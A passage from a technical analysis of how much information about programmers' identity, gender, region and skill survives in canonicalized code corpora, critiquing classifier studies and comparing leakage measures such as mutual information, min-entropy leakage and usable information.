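To balance the datasets, Abdullah kept every program by a woman but only 6% of the men's programs on GitHub and 11% of those on Codeforces. This left fewer programs per man, so women are much more likely than men to appear in both training and test data.

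This overlap could raise the scores a lot. Suppose that men and women write code exactly alike, but a classifier recognises who wrote 60% of the test programs from their other work. It gets the gender right for those programs and guesses the rest, half of them correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. Abuhamad and colleagues' system picked the right author out of 8,903 contestants 92% of the time, so recognising thousands of people is feasible.

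Copied files cause a similar problem. Abdullah treated the owner of a GitHub project as the author of its files, and excluded projects that GitHub lists as copies of others. But people also copy single files by hand. One of the sample programs in the thesis begins with a copyright notice from the open-source browser Chromium. If several people's projects contain this file, it can appear in both training and test data, and each copy's label describes the project's owner rather than whoever wrote the file.

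Abdullah also trained a single BERT model on programs from both sites. On GitHub, its accuracy fell from 82% to 77% for gender and from 89% to 79% for region. Abdullah attributes the drop to the loss of features specific to each site, which could include the habits of individual people. Abdullah did not try training on one site and testing on the other, which would have been a stricter test because few people are likely to appear in both datasets.

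### What the gender labels measure

Neither GitHub nor Codeforces records gender, so Abdullah inferred it from first names with the online service genderize.io. The service returns the likelier of two genders and its probability. Abdullah accepted any result with a probability of at least 0.5, but the likelier of two options always meets that threshold, so the rule excludes only names for which the service returns no gender.

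Even a small error rate matters here because men wrote so many more of the programs. On GitHub, 477,507 programs had a male label and 27,176 a female one. If the service mislabeled 2% of the men's programs as women's, about 9,700 of the 27,176 would be by men, or more than a third. A classifier that always predicted the programmer's true gender would then match the labels in the balanced dataset only about 82% of the time. Abdullah cites accuracies of up to 96.6% for the service, so 2% is not a pessimistic assumption.

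Such errors are also unlikely to be random. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany, and many Chinese names lose the characters that hint at gender when people write them in Latin letters. A classifier that can guess the programmer's country can therefore predict some of the wrong labels.

The sampling tied gender to country even more closely. According to the thesis's appendices, all the men in the balanced GitHub dataset came from ten countries, while the women could come from anywhere. Only about 8,900 of the 27,176 women's programs came from those ten countries. A rule that labels programs male if they came from the ten countries, and female otherwise, would be right 84% of the time, slightly more often than BERT. On Codeforces, a rule that labels programs male if they came from the five smaller economies among the ten countries, and female otherwise, would score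 71%, compared with 77% for BERT.

BERT's results for region suggest that it can infer something about the country from the code, even though the country was not an input. It cannot have followed the GitHub rule exactly. That rule would get a third of the women's programs wrong and none of the men's, whereas BERT's precision (the share of its answers for each label that were correct) suggests that it made about as many mistakes on the women's programs as on the men's. Still, imperfect guesses about country could account for much of its score.

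The random forests had a different shortcut, code quality. To balance the Codeforces data, Abdullah took up to a fixed number of men's programs from each combination of country, skill and code quality, which gave extra weight to rare combinations. In the five larger economies, the quality formula rated 17% of all the men's programs as good, but 41% of those in the balanced dataset. It rated 22% of programs by women from the same countries as good.

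The quality score was one of the forest's twelve inputs. A rule that labels good programs male and all others female would be right about 60% of the time in those countries if both genders were weighted equally. The forest scored 61% on the whole dataset, so the sampling alone might explain most of its advantage over guessing.

### Region and skill

Abdullah defined region by the size of a country's economy rather than by geography. The "high GDP" class contains the United States, China, India, Russia and Japan, each with a gross domestic product above one trillion dollars and more than a million new GitHub accounts in 2023. The "steady GDP" class contains Argentina, Singapore, Vietnam, Bangladesh and Egypt, which have smaller economies but at least 600,000 new accounts each. Despite the name, Abdullah did not select these countries by economic growth.

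A program by someone in Japan is thus in the same class as one from India, and a program from Argentina is in the same class as one from Vietnam. A classifier can do well by learning clues to each country, without finding any habit common to a whole class. Gender may also have helped the classifier, since women wrote a third of the GitHub programs in the high-GDP class and about 1% of those in the other.

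Comments, strings and names are the most obvious clues to a country. Abdullah describes no step that removes them before BERT processes the code, and an example in the thesis shows a comment in BERT's input. A comment or an error message in Spanish would suggest Argentina. Names can be just as informative. One sample program from Codeforces has an array called `urm`, which stores the position of the next "1" in a string. The name probably abbreviates *următor*, Romanian for "next".

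BERT's score on source text therefore does not show how well it would do on renamed code without comments. The version that Abdullah used ignores indentation, line breaks and capital letters, so a formatter alone would make little difference to its score.

Abdullah labeled each programmer's skill by the highest rank they had ever reached on Codeforces. He acknowledges that this label may not match their ability when they wrote the code. The class names are also misleading, since two thirds of the programs in the "newbie" class came from people who had reached Codeforces's Expert rank.

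The contest problems may also reveal skill. Codeforces holds separate contests for people with different ratings, so some of the 50 problems probably attracted stronger programmers than others. Because each problem has solutions in both the training and test data, a classifier could learn to recognise the problem and guess the skill of those who usually solve it. No canonicalizer could remove this clue, because it depends on what the program does.

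Yasir and Kabir (2022), in *Exploring the Impact of Code Style in Identifying Good Programmers*, avoided this by training a separate classifier for each problem, which also reduces the chance that the same person appears in both training and test data. They used C++ programs from Google Code Jam and defined good programmers as those who reached the third main round, fewer than 300 of about 11,000 each year. Their features were 30 measures of layout and word use.

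The programs fell into four groups, depending on whether people indented with tabs or spaces and where they put opening braces, but good programmers were spread almost evenly among them. The best classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 65%, compared with 49% for a dummy classifier. This is better evidence than Abdullah's 75% that code reveals skill, although the effect is modest. Some features, such as nesting depth and the average number of parameters per function, do not depend on formatting.

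### What might survive canonicalization

None of these studies tested trait predictors on canonicalized or compiled code, but how some of the features work suggests which would survive. Removing comments and running a formatter would eliminate the differences in comments and most of those in blank lines. Renaming would leave many of the other metrics unchanged. Halstead metrics, for example, depend on how many different names there are and how often they appear, not on the names themselves. The last line of the `hcf` function shown earlier uses three different names a total of four times, and changing them to `func_0`, `var_0` and `var_1` affects neither count. But if a renaming tool reuses `var_0` in every function, the number of different names in the whole program falls.

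Renaming also leaves cyclomatic complexity unchanged, and software can calculate it from a syntax tree. The `hcf` function has a complexity of 2 because it contains one test, and moving its last line into an `else` does not add another. Compilation changes the metrics more, since an optimizer can remove branches or copy one function into another, but a program that needs many branches will usually keep many of them.

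Abdullah's random forests used all twelve metrics together, so their scores do not show how much the metrics that survive canonicalization contribute. To find out, researchers could canonicalize the programs, recalculate the metrics and retrain the forests. They would need to keep all of each person's programs in either the training set or the test set, and draw men and women from the same countries in the same proportions. Ideally, the programmers would report their own gender, as in the 2015 study. For skill, the training data should also exclude the test problems.

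Researchers can check whether a classifier is recognising individuals by randomly assigning each person to one of two groups, labelling all of that person's programs with the group, and training and testing a classifier as before. Members of a group have nothing in common except the label, so an accuracy clearly above 50% means that the same people, or copies of the same files, are in both the training and test sets. Keeping all of each person's programs in one set should bring the accuracy back to about 50%.

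Even a well-designed predictor has an advantage over an AI system that learns only from the corpus, because researchers give the predictor labels. Without labels, the system might learn that programs with many short functions tend to share other features, but it would have no basis for connecting those features with women or with Vietnam. Text inside the programs can provide that connection. If some programs print messages in Vietnamese, the system could learn which features go with that language and then recognise them in programs that print nothing.

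## Turning test scores into bits of leakage

Accuracy figures are hard to compare when the number of classes differs. Horlboge and colleagues' retrained classifiers identified the right author among 30 up to 24% of the time after Tigress had obfuscated the contest programs. Abdullah's BERT model predicted gender on GitHub, using two labels, with 82.2% accuracy. Converting both results into bits puts them on one scale. However, researchers define leaked information in several ways, and these definitions give values from 0.42 to 2.85 bits for the 24% result.

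### Mutual information and Fano's inequality

For 30 equally likely authors, the uncertainty H(A) before anyone looks at a program is log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits. The mutual information, the average number of bits that a program X reveals about its author, is this figure minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(A;X) = H(A) − H(A|X)

Nobody can calculate H(A|X) directly for real code, because that would require the probability that each author writes each possible program. But a classifier's error rate, e, puts a limit on H(A|X).

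Imagine sending the true author's name to somebody who already has the classifier's guess. The message first states whether the guess is right. This takes h(e) bits on average, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If the guess is wrong, the message must also pick out one of the other N − 1 authors, which takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The remaining uncertainty cannot be greater than the average cost of this message:

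H(A|X) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(N − 1)

This is Fano's inequality, in the form proved in *Quantum information theory*. For the 24% result, e is 0.76. The two terms are 0.80 and 3.69 bits, so at most 4.49 of the original 4.91 bits of uncertainty remain. Each program therefore reveals at least 0.42 bits about its author on average.

Many texts use a simpler version that replaces h(e) with its maximum of one bit. The version in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) guarantees only 0.18 bits here. With two equally likely classes, it guarantees nothing, so trait predictors need the exact form.

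### Three corpora with nearly the same accuracy

The 0.42 bits are a minimum, and according to *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016), the true value may be far higher. Three invented corpora, each with 30 equally likely authors, show why.

- **Hints.** Every program points weakly to one author, who wrote it with 24% probability. The other 29 authors are equally likely, at 2.6% each. The mutual information is 0.42 bits, exactly Fano's minimum.
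- **Signatures.** About 21% of the programs contain the author's email address, and the rest reveal nothing. The best guess is again right 24% of the time, but the mutual information is 1.05 bits.
- **Teams.** The authors belong to seven teams of four or five people, and each program reveals its author's team but nothing else. The best guess is right 23% of the time, and the mutual information is 2.80 bits.

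Accuracy alone therefore cannot determine the mutual information, as *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) also notes. It presents Fano's lower bound on the information for a given accuracy alongside Kovalevskij's upper bound. If no classifier could exceed 24% accuracy, the mutual information would be at most 2.84 bits. A test cannot show that no better classifier is possible, so the only certain upper limit is the full 4.91 bits.

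A researcher can get a better estimate from the confusion matrix, which counts how often the classifier gives each name to each author's programs. In the team corpus, all the wrong guesses would fall within the right team, and the mutual information between guess and author would reflect this. But a matrix for 30 authors has 900 cells, so with only 240 test files, most would be empty, and chance patterns in the rest would look like information.

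### The chance of a correct guess

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when an attacker has a good chance of success. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) demonstrates this with two short programs that each leak information about a secret number. Suppose the number has 32 bits and all values are equally likely. One program prints the whole number if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the last five bits.

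Measured by mutual information, the program that prints five bits leaks slightly more, at 5 bits against 4.17. Yet an attacker who sees its output has one chance in 134 million of guessing the number, while the program that sometimes prints everything lets the attacker guess correctly an eighth of the time.

Smith therefore proposes measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. The vulnerability V(A) is the probability that the best single guess is right before the attacker sees anything. Afterwards it is V(A|X), the best accuracy that any classifier can reach, which Wang and colleagues derived for normalized code. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the improvement:

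min-entropy leakage = log₂ (V(A|X) / V(A))

It answers the question of how many times likelier a correct guess becomes. For the number that Smith's programs leak, it is about 29 bits when one program sometimes prints everything, and 5 bits when the other prints the last five bits. For 30 authors and 24% accuracy, it is

log₂ (0.24 / (1/30)) = log₂ (0.24 × 30) = log₂ 7.2 = 2.85 bits

Strictly, this is also a minimum, because V(A|X) refers to the best possible classifier and the one tested may not be the best.

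The gap between 2.85 and 0.42 bits comes from how the two measures treat wrong guesses. Min-entropy leakage depends only on the best guess, which is right 24% of the time, or 7.2 times the chance rate. Mutual information also depends on how much uncertainty remains among the other authors. That uncertainty is large in the hint corpus, where 29 people are still equally likely whenever the guess is wrong. In the team corpus only three or four others are possible, so the two measures nearly agree. When all authors are equally likely, mutual information never exceeds min-entropy leakage.

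Both figures also have a sampling error. The contest dataset had 240 files, so a measured accuracy of 24% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Min-entropy leakage could be from 2.5 to 3.1 bits, and Fano's minimum from 0.26 to 0.60 bits. The true margins are probably wider, because each author wrote eight of the files and results for files by the same author are not independent.

### The same calculation for a trait

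Abdullah balanced the two classes for the gender predictor, so gender has one bit of entropy and chance accuracy is 50%. The predictor's 82.2% accuracy gives a min-entropy leakage of log₂(0.822 × 2) = 0.72 bits. With two classes, knowing that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer, so the second term of Fano's inequality is zero and the mutual information is at least 1 − h(0.178) = 0.32 bits.

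| | 30 authors, 24% accuracy | Two classes, 82.2% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before seeing the program | 4.91 bits | 1 bit |
| Accuracy compared with chance | 7.2 times | 1.64 times |
| Min-entropy leakage (minimum) | 2.85 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Mutual information (minimum) | 0.42 bits | 0.32 bits |

The authorship classifier's 24% result corresponds to more bits on both measures than the gender predictor's 82.2% result, even though it looks much weaker. But the gender predictor recovered a larger share of the available information, at least 32% compared with at least 9% for the authorship classifier.

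The two-class figures apply only to a balanced dataset. In Abdullah's full GitHub collection, about 5% of the programs labeled male or female were labeled female. The uncertainty about the label is therefore only 0.30 bits, so the average leakage per program could not reach 0.32 bits. Always guessing "male" would be right 95% of the time, so min-entropy leakage could be at most 0.08 bits. Anyone who reports leakage in bits should also report how common each class was.

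Converting a score into bits does not correct flaws in the test, either, so some of the 0.32 bits may come from recognising individuals.

### Attackers with other goals

Min-entropy leakage assumes that the attacker has one guess and gains nothing from a near miss. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, remove this restriction. Their g-leakage uses a gain function g(w, a), the benefit to the attacker of choosing action w when the true author is a. The leakage is the logarithm of how much the best expected gain improves once the attacker sees the program:

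g-leakage = log₂ ( Σₓ max_w Σₐ P(a, x) g(w, a) / max_w Σₐ P(a) g(w, a) )

If the gain is 1 for the right name and 0 for any other, this is min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions can represent an attacker who has several guesses, or who only wants to know a property of the author, such as nationality.

Suppose an investigator may name five suspects and gains 1 if the author is among them. Without seeing the program, the chance of success is 5 in 30, or 17%. Seeing it raises the chance to 34% in the hint and signature corpora, and to 100% in the team corpus, where no team has more than five members. Now suppose a wrong accusation is harmful, so the investigator gains 1 for a right name, 0.5 for staying silent and 0 for a wrong name. Seeing the program then helps only in the signature corpus, because no program in the other corpora makes any one author more likely than not.

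| Corpus | Mutual information | One guess | Five suspects | Option to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | 0.42 bits | 2.85 bits | 1.05 bits | 0 |
| Signatures | 1.05 bits | 2.85 bits | 1.05 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Teams | 2.80 bits | 2.81 bits | 2.58 bits | 0 |

None of the g-leakages in the table is larger than the min-entropy leakage, which is the figure for one guess. This holds whenever the authors are equally likely and the gains are never negative, so min-entropy leakage is a useful worst case, provided it is computed from the best possible accuracy. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) develops a related worst case, the maximum over everything about the secret that an attacker might want to guess.

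These figures are for a single program, and having several programs by the same person helps an attacker much more in some corpora than in others. With eight programs from the signature corpus, there is an 85% chance that at least one contains the email address. The hints would also add up if they were independent. In the team corpus, however, even a thousand programs would reveal nothing beyond the team. Tests on single files cannot distinguish these cases, so measuring the risk for a corpus that groups files by author requires testing on groups.

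### Information that a given learner can use

Mutual information, min-entropy leakage and g-leakage all assume an attacker with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. An attacker who knows the public key could recover the original with unlimited computation, so the encrypted text contains all of the original's information, but a person or an ordinary language model would learn almost nothing from it.

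Usable information measures what a stated class of models, written V, can extract. Each model f in the class outputs a probability for every possible author. Its log loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the true author. Xu and colleagues compare the lowest log loss that the class can achieve without the program with the lowest it can achieve with it:

I_V(X → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|X)

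The definition of usable information requires that any prediction a model in the class V can make is also available to a model in V that ignores its input, so seeing the program can never make the best result worse. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a narrower class, such as random forests with these features, it is normally lower.

In practice, a researcher trains a classifier, measures its log loss on test programs and subtracts that from the initial uncertainty. The result depends on the probabilities the classifier assigns, not only on its accuracy. For example, a classifier might be right 24% of the time, always give its first choice a probability of 24% and divide the rest equally among the other choices. Its log loss would be 4.49 bits, so it would extract 0.42 bits. This is Fano's minimum again, because the probabilities reflect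 only the first choice and how often it is right.

If the classifier makes the same guesses but gives each a probability of 90%, its log loss rises to 6.25 bits. This overconfidence lowers the estimate to −1.35 bits, which is worse than ignoring the program, even though the clues are still there. Researchers should therefore adjust the probabilities on separate data before calculating usable information. A classifier that gives higher probabilities to guesses that are more likely to be right can score well above 0.42 bits, as it would in the signature corpus.

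Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of an estimate from n examples, which they present as an advantage over mutual information. The limit has two parts. One depends on how easily the class of models fits random noise, and the other is

2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

where B is the largest size that a log probability can have and 1 − 2δ is the confidence level. If no probability is below one in a thousand, B is about 10 bits. For 240 files and 95% confidence, this part alone is 3.5 bits, so the guarantee is useless for a dataset of that size. Reducing it to 0.1 bits would take about 300,000 files. Actual errors are usually much smaller than such worst-case limits, but small authorship datasets cannot give precise estimates with a proof attached.

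Usable information is the measure closest to what a corpus builder wants to know, because the builder can choose V to resemble the system that will learn from the corpus. Description-length probing, a method for examining trained models, uses the same log loss but also accounts for how many examples the learner needs.

### The k-uncertainty score

Horlboge and colleagues argue that accuracy overstates how well a programmer is protected. A government looking for the author of banned software may investigate the second and third names on the list as well as the first. They therefore propose a score based on the classifier's confidence in each author. It takes the k confidences closest to the true author's, including the true author's own, and subtracts their range from one:

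u = 1 − (max − min)

A score of u = 1 means the true author is indistinguishable from k − 1 others, and a score near 0 means the author stands out. Suppose a classifier's confidences in four authors are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0), and k is 3. If the first author wrote the program, the three closest values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so u is 0.3. If the second author wrote it, the three closest values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, so u is 0.9.

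For n authors, the researchers suggest treating a score above 1 − 1/n (0.967 for 30 authors) as adequate protection. They stress that this threshold is a rule of thumb and depends on what the confidence values mean.

After retraining, the neural network's scores on the contest code fell into two groups, with some authors well hidden and others perfectly identifiable. An average accuracy would not reveal this split.

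But an author can still be identifiable when the score is high. On contest code with none of the four treatments, the random forest scored 0.84 with k = 5, although it identified the right author 69% of the time. The neural network was right 75% of the time and scored 0.26. The accuracies are similar, so the difference in scores comes mainly from how the two classifiers distribute their confidence. A forest's confidences are averages over many trees whose predictions often differ. If it assigns 19% to the right author and about 3% to each of the other 29, it scores 0.84 and still picks the right author.

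A classifier can pass even the suggested threshold and still name the right author every time. For example, one that always gives the true author 6% and everyone else 3.2% scores 0.972, which passes. An attacker could also lower the score by sharpening the confidences, without any change to the code. The score is therefore useful for comparing treatments under one classifier, but it is a poor measure of how much information a corpus contains. Log loss also uses the full list of confidences, and it would show how well both of these classifiers identify authors, provided that the researcher first adjusts their probabilities.

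### Why processing cannot add information

A canonicalizer takes a program X and produces c(X), and a classifier uses c(X) to make a guess. According to the data-processing inequality, no step in such a chain can increase the information about the author:

I(A; guess) ≤ I(A; c(X)) ≤ I(A;X)

The same is true of min-entropy leakage, and of g-leakage for every gain function, because an attacker with the original program could always run the canonicalizer.

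The inequality also applies to an AI system trained on the canonicalized corpus. Let D be the original corpus, M the trained model and H, on its own, the facts about people in general. Then

I(H;M) ≤ I(H;c(D)) ≤ I(H;D)

A proof that the canonicalized corpus c(D) holds almost no information about people would apply to every model trained only on c(D), however capable. Tests can instead provide evidence that c(D) does hold such information. If a probe finds a fact about people in a model's activations, and the model had no other source, then c(D) must have contained that fact, and so must the original corpus.

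The condition that there is no other source is easy to break. A model gets information about people from elsewhere if it starts from weights trained on web text or learns from human ratings. The canonicalizer can also be a source, whether it is a language model that invents descriptive names or a fixed rule that records programmers' preferences. In that case, c(D) can contain facts about people that D did not, without contradicting the inequality.

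Usable information does not obey the inequality. Decrypting a message leaves its mutual information with the sender's plans unchanged, but greatly increases what a reader can use. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation because processing only makes existing information easier to use. They agree on the mathematics and differ only in wording. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends the idea with a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in data, leaving out whatever looks random to it. The measure covers all kinds of structure, so it would not separate facts about people from facts about programming.

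Canonicalization can work like decryption. Wang and colleagues' normalizer, for example, let classifiers once again identify who wrote disguised programs. A learner with limited resources may therefore learn more about people from a canonicalized corpus than from the original, even if the rewriting has removed some of the information about them.

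## Why a failed classifier does not show that the information is gone

When a classifier does no better than chance, the programs may still carry information about their authors that a different classifier could extract. Beating chance on programs outside the training data does prove that the information is there. A test can therefore establish a minimum amount of leakage but not a maximum.

The best possible accuracy lies between the accuracy of the classifier tested and 100%. For Tigress, the strongest of the obfuscators tested earlier, the classifier scored 24% with 30 authors, so the min-entropy leakage is between 2.85 and 4.91 bits. When Horlboge and colleagues removed the clues that Tigress had left, the score fell to 7.1%, which lowered the minimum to 1.1 bits but left the maximum at 4.91.

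### Clues that the classifier cannot read

Suppose every file in a canonicalized corpus contains its author's name, encrypted with a public key that is also in the file. The encryption adds random padding, so two files by the same person contain different strings. Without the padding, each author would have a fixed string that a classifier could learn. An attacker with unlimited computing time could encrypt every author's name with every possible padding until one result matched. Each file therefore fully determines its author, and with 30 authors the mutual information is 4.91 bits. Every practical classifier would still score about 3%, however many files it had for training. If somebody published the private key, a classifier could decrypt the names and score 100% on the same corpus.

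In a more ordinary case, a classifier fails because it is too weak to use a clue that a stronger one could use. This happened in research on website fingerprinting, where an eavesdropper tries to identify the web page somebody is visiting from the timing and direction of encrypted packets. *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015) introduced WTF-PAD, which adds dummy packets to hide these patterns. It reports that the defence reduced a classifier to random guessing when people could also visit pages the eavesdropper was not monitoring, or had several tabs open. *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) then used a deep neural network to identify pages behind the same defence with over 90% accuracy. Some of that improvement came from an easier test, in which people visited only monitored pages, but the padded traffic still contained the patterns the network used.

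Results on code are similar. On the LeetCode programs described earlier, an older neural network identified the right author 32% of the time, while a fine-tuned language model did so 74% of the time. Testing only the older network would have greatly underestimated the leakage.

### Too few files to notice

Horlboge and colleagues describe their 7.1% as close to guessing. It amounts to 17 correct answers out of 240, where guessing would get eight on average. If every guess is random and independent of the others, the probability of doing at least this well is

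P(17 or more) = Σₖ₌₁₇²⁴⁰ C(240, k) (1/30)ᵏ (29/30)²⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 320. The neural network's 14 correct answers have a probability of about 3%. Doubling the 0.003, to allow for picking the better of two classifiers, still gives only 0.6%. The programs therefore probably still revealed something about their authors.

But the guesses may not be independent. The researchers tested each task with a classifier trained on the other seven, so every file served for both training and testing. If two similar files from different tasks have the same author, each can help the classifier identify the author of the other, so correct answers will tend to come in pairs. If they always did, the probability of such a high score by chance would be between 2% and 5%. A researcher can avoid assuming independence by shuffling the authors' names within each task, retraining the classifier, and repeating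 this many times to see how often it gets at least 17 right.

A smaller test would probably have missed the signal. On a single task with 30 files, 7.1% accuracy would mean about two correct answers, compared with an average of one from guessing. Guessing would get two or more right 26% of the time.

*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) describes some European passports whose chips took slightly different times to answer a replayed message, which let an attacker track a particular passport. Other researchers proposed padding the response times to hide the difference, and tested the result with a statistical tool called leakiEst, which found no evidence of a leak in two of four cases. On the same data, Cherubin and colleagues trained classifiers that recognised the passport 51% and 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. They attribute the disagreement to the small dataset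 of about 1,000 examples and to leakiEst's requirement of 95% confidence. The 54% is fair evidence of a leak, but the 51% could easily be luck, since 1,000 examples leave a margin of error of about three points.

### Many weak guesses

A clue that is almost useless in one file can be decisive in a hundred. Suppose a trait predictor for two equally common groups is right 55% of the time, which is equivalent to at least 0.007 bits per file. An attacker has 101 files by the same person and goes with the majority of the predictions. If the predictor's errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

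Σₖ₌₅₁¹⁰¹ C(101, k) 0.55ᵏ 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.84

With 1,001 files, this rises to 99.9%. But if a researcher tested the predictor on 240 files one at a time, it would get 132 right on average, and random guessing does that well about 7% of the time. With that result, a researcher using the usual 5% threshold would report no significant leak.

Whether errors are independent across files matters here too. If the predictor is wrong because a person's style is unusual for their group, it will be wrong on most of that person's files, and pooling the predictions will reinforce the error.

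Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017), in *Git Blame Who?*, measured the effect of pooling on real code. They collected C++ projects from GitHub and used `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line, to split shared files into single-author fragments. In a subset from 15 programmers, 54% of the fragments were a single line and only 8% had ten lines or more.

For 106 programmers with at least 150 fragments each, a random forest correctly identified the author of a single fragment about 73% of the time. Dauber and colleagues then averaged the forest's probabilities for each candidate across several fragments by the same person and chose the candidate with the highest average. This works because different wrong candidates tend to score well on different fragments, while the true author scores fairly well on most of them. Accuracy rose above 95% for pairs of fragments and to 99% for groups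 of at least 15. Weak classifiers gained the most, with some rising from 38% accuracy on single fragments to over 90% on groups of ten.

The 73% may partly reflect subject matter, because ordinary cross-validation can put neighbouring fragments of a file in both the training and test data. Horlboge and colleagues cite a lower figure, 61% for 104 programmers, from a later version of the study. The method also needs fragments already linked to one person, for instance through an account. A corpus builder can make fragments harder to link by shuffling the files and deleting account names.

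Shuffling does not stop a learner from picking up habits that people share, because the learner can pool files from all authors. Suppose people put the smaller quantity on the left of a comparison 50.5% of the time, for no technical reason. Using this habit to guess the order in a single file would give the right answer only 50.5% of the time, which looks like failure. Across a million independent files, however, the preference is ten standard errors away from an even split, so the learner would almost certainly detect it.

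### A different question

An authorship classifier can't use habits that all its candidates share to tell them apart, as in the earlier example of the loop counter `i`. If all 30 contestants forgot to handle an empty list, even a perfect classifier with unlimited data would not reveal this, but a learner could still infer from the code that people overlook empty lists.

### A theorem about every possible attacker

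Testing classifiers one by one cannot establish anonymity, and Horlboge and colleagues prove that a canonicalizer that is safe against all classifiers is impossible in general. They call a program k-anonymous against an attribution method (any procedure that assigns each candidate author a confidence) if the true author's confidence equals that of at least k − 1 others and no single author has the highest confidence. A program is universally k-anonymous if it is k-anonymous against every possible attribution method. They show that no algorithm can turn every program into a universally k-anonymous one that behaves the same way.

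The proof assumes that such an algorithm, Y, exists and uses it to solve a problem that no algorithm can solve. The proof starts with two different programs, p₁ by Ann and p₂ by Ben.

- **The programs behave alike.** If Y(p₁) and Y(p₂) differ, call the difference δ. Somebody could then build an attribution method that names Ann whenever δ is present and Ben otherwise. Y would have failed against that method, so it must give both programs exactly the same form.
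- **The programs behave differently.** Y preserves behaviour, so Y(p₁) and Y(p₂) must differ.

Together, these give

Y(p₁) = Y(p₂) if and only if p₁ and p₂ are equivalent

Anyone could therefore find out whether two programs are equivalent by running Y on both and comparing the results. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, so Y cannot exist.

The definition is stricter than it looks because the researchers allow any attribution method that does at least as well as random guessing. If everyone wrote the same number of programs, a method that ignores the code and always names Ann with 90% confidence would qualify. No program is k-anonymous against that method, even if Ann and Ben submitted identical files. Read literally, universal k-anonymity is therefore impossible for reasons unrelated to computation. The proof's useful result is that no algorithm can bring all equivalent programs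 to one form.

Even this result depends on requiring a method to handle every program in a general-purpose language. If two functions each take two 32-bit numbers and always finish, a computer could in principle compare them by trying all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. For a fixed corpus, a finite table could list the right form for each program, although there is no general method for filling it in.

The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it also provides no estimate of how many bits a particular corpus leaks on average, because its proof assumes that any difference between equivalent programs comes from the authors' styles. Suppose Ann and Ben each write `i = i + 1` half the time and `i = 1 + i` the other half, and the canonicalizer keeps both forms. An attribution method based on this difference could separate one chosen pair of programs, but over many programs it would be right only half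 the time, because the mutual information between author and form is zero. Conversely, a perfect standard form would not hide the authors if Ann wrote only payroll software and Ben wrote only games.

### What a sample can prove about mutual information

No calculation from a sample of programs can give a useful upper limit on I(A;X) that holds for every possible distribution. Suppose a fixed random table assigns every possible program to one of 30 authors, and only that author ever writes it. Each program then reveals its author completely. Now suppose that a lottery picks the author each time a program appears, so that programs reveal nothing about their authors. As long as no program appears twice, samples from the two cases look the same, because both consist of different programs with random names attached. Any calculation that gives a low limit for the lottery will therefore also give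 one for the table.

Real authors have habits, so real code resembles neither world. But the assumption that similar programs tend to have the same author comes from outside the sample, and an upper limit is only as reliable as that assumption.

Lower limits are possible, but they cannot be very large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that calculates a lower limit from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that for N of at least 50, with a probability of at least 96%, the result will not exceed

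2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits

The proof uses the same calculation as the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. Repeats become likely once the sample size approaches the square root of the number of possible values. If a variable has many more than N² rare values, a sample of N will hardly ever contain the same rare value twice, so it looks the same whether the number of rare values is a large multiple of N² or infinite. In the finite case, the entropy is only about 2 ln N plus a constant. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a method that must be correct in both cases cannot give a higher estimate than that.

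Sample size limits how much shared information can be proved without assumptions, but this limit does not affect authorship tests. With 240 files the limit is 23 bits, and naming one of 30 authors takes only 4.91. The limit would matter for measuring how much canonicalized code reveals about its deleted comments, which might be hundreds of bits. McAllester and Stratos estimated that related news articles share about 120 bits. They trained their models on 68,348 pairs of articles, but proving a minimum of 120 bits without assumptions would take about 10¹⁷ pairs.

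They trained one model to predict an article by itself and another to predict it from a related article, then estimated the mutual information by subtracting the second log loss from the first. Each log loss is an upper limit on an entropy, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the mutual information. Authorship is simpler, because a researcher who chooses how many programs each author contributes knows H(A) exactly. Subtracting the classifier's expected log loss from H(A), as in the estimate of usable information, therefore gives a lower limit on I(A;X).

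An upper limit on the remaining information would require proof that no model could achieve a lower log loss. McAllester and Stratos say that such a proof would have to rule out models far better than current ones, and that it would not be surprising if this were infeasible.

### Estimating the best attacker's error

Some security researchers have tried to estimate what the best possible attacker could do without building one. The smallest error that any classifier can achieve is called the Bayes error, R\*. Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, estimated it for website fingerprinting with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each item the label of the most similar training example. A theorem from 1967 links the error of this simple classifier, R_NN, to the Bayes error. With L equally likely labels and unlimited training data,

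R\* ≥ (L − 1)/L × (1 − √(1 − L/(L − 1) × R_NN))

Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier misattributes 90% of canonicalized programs by 30 authors. The formula gives a Bayes error of at least 71%, so no attacker could be right more than 29% of the time.

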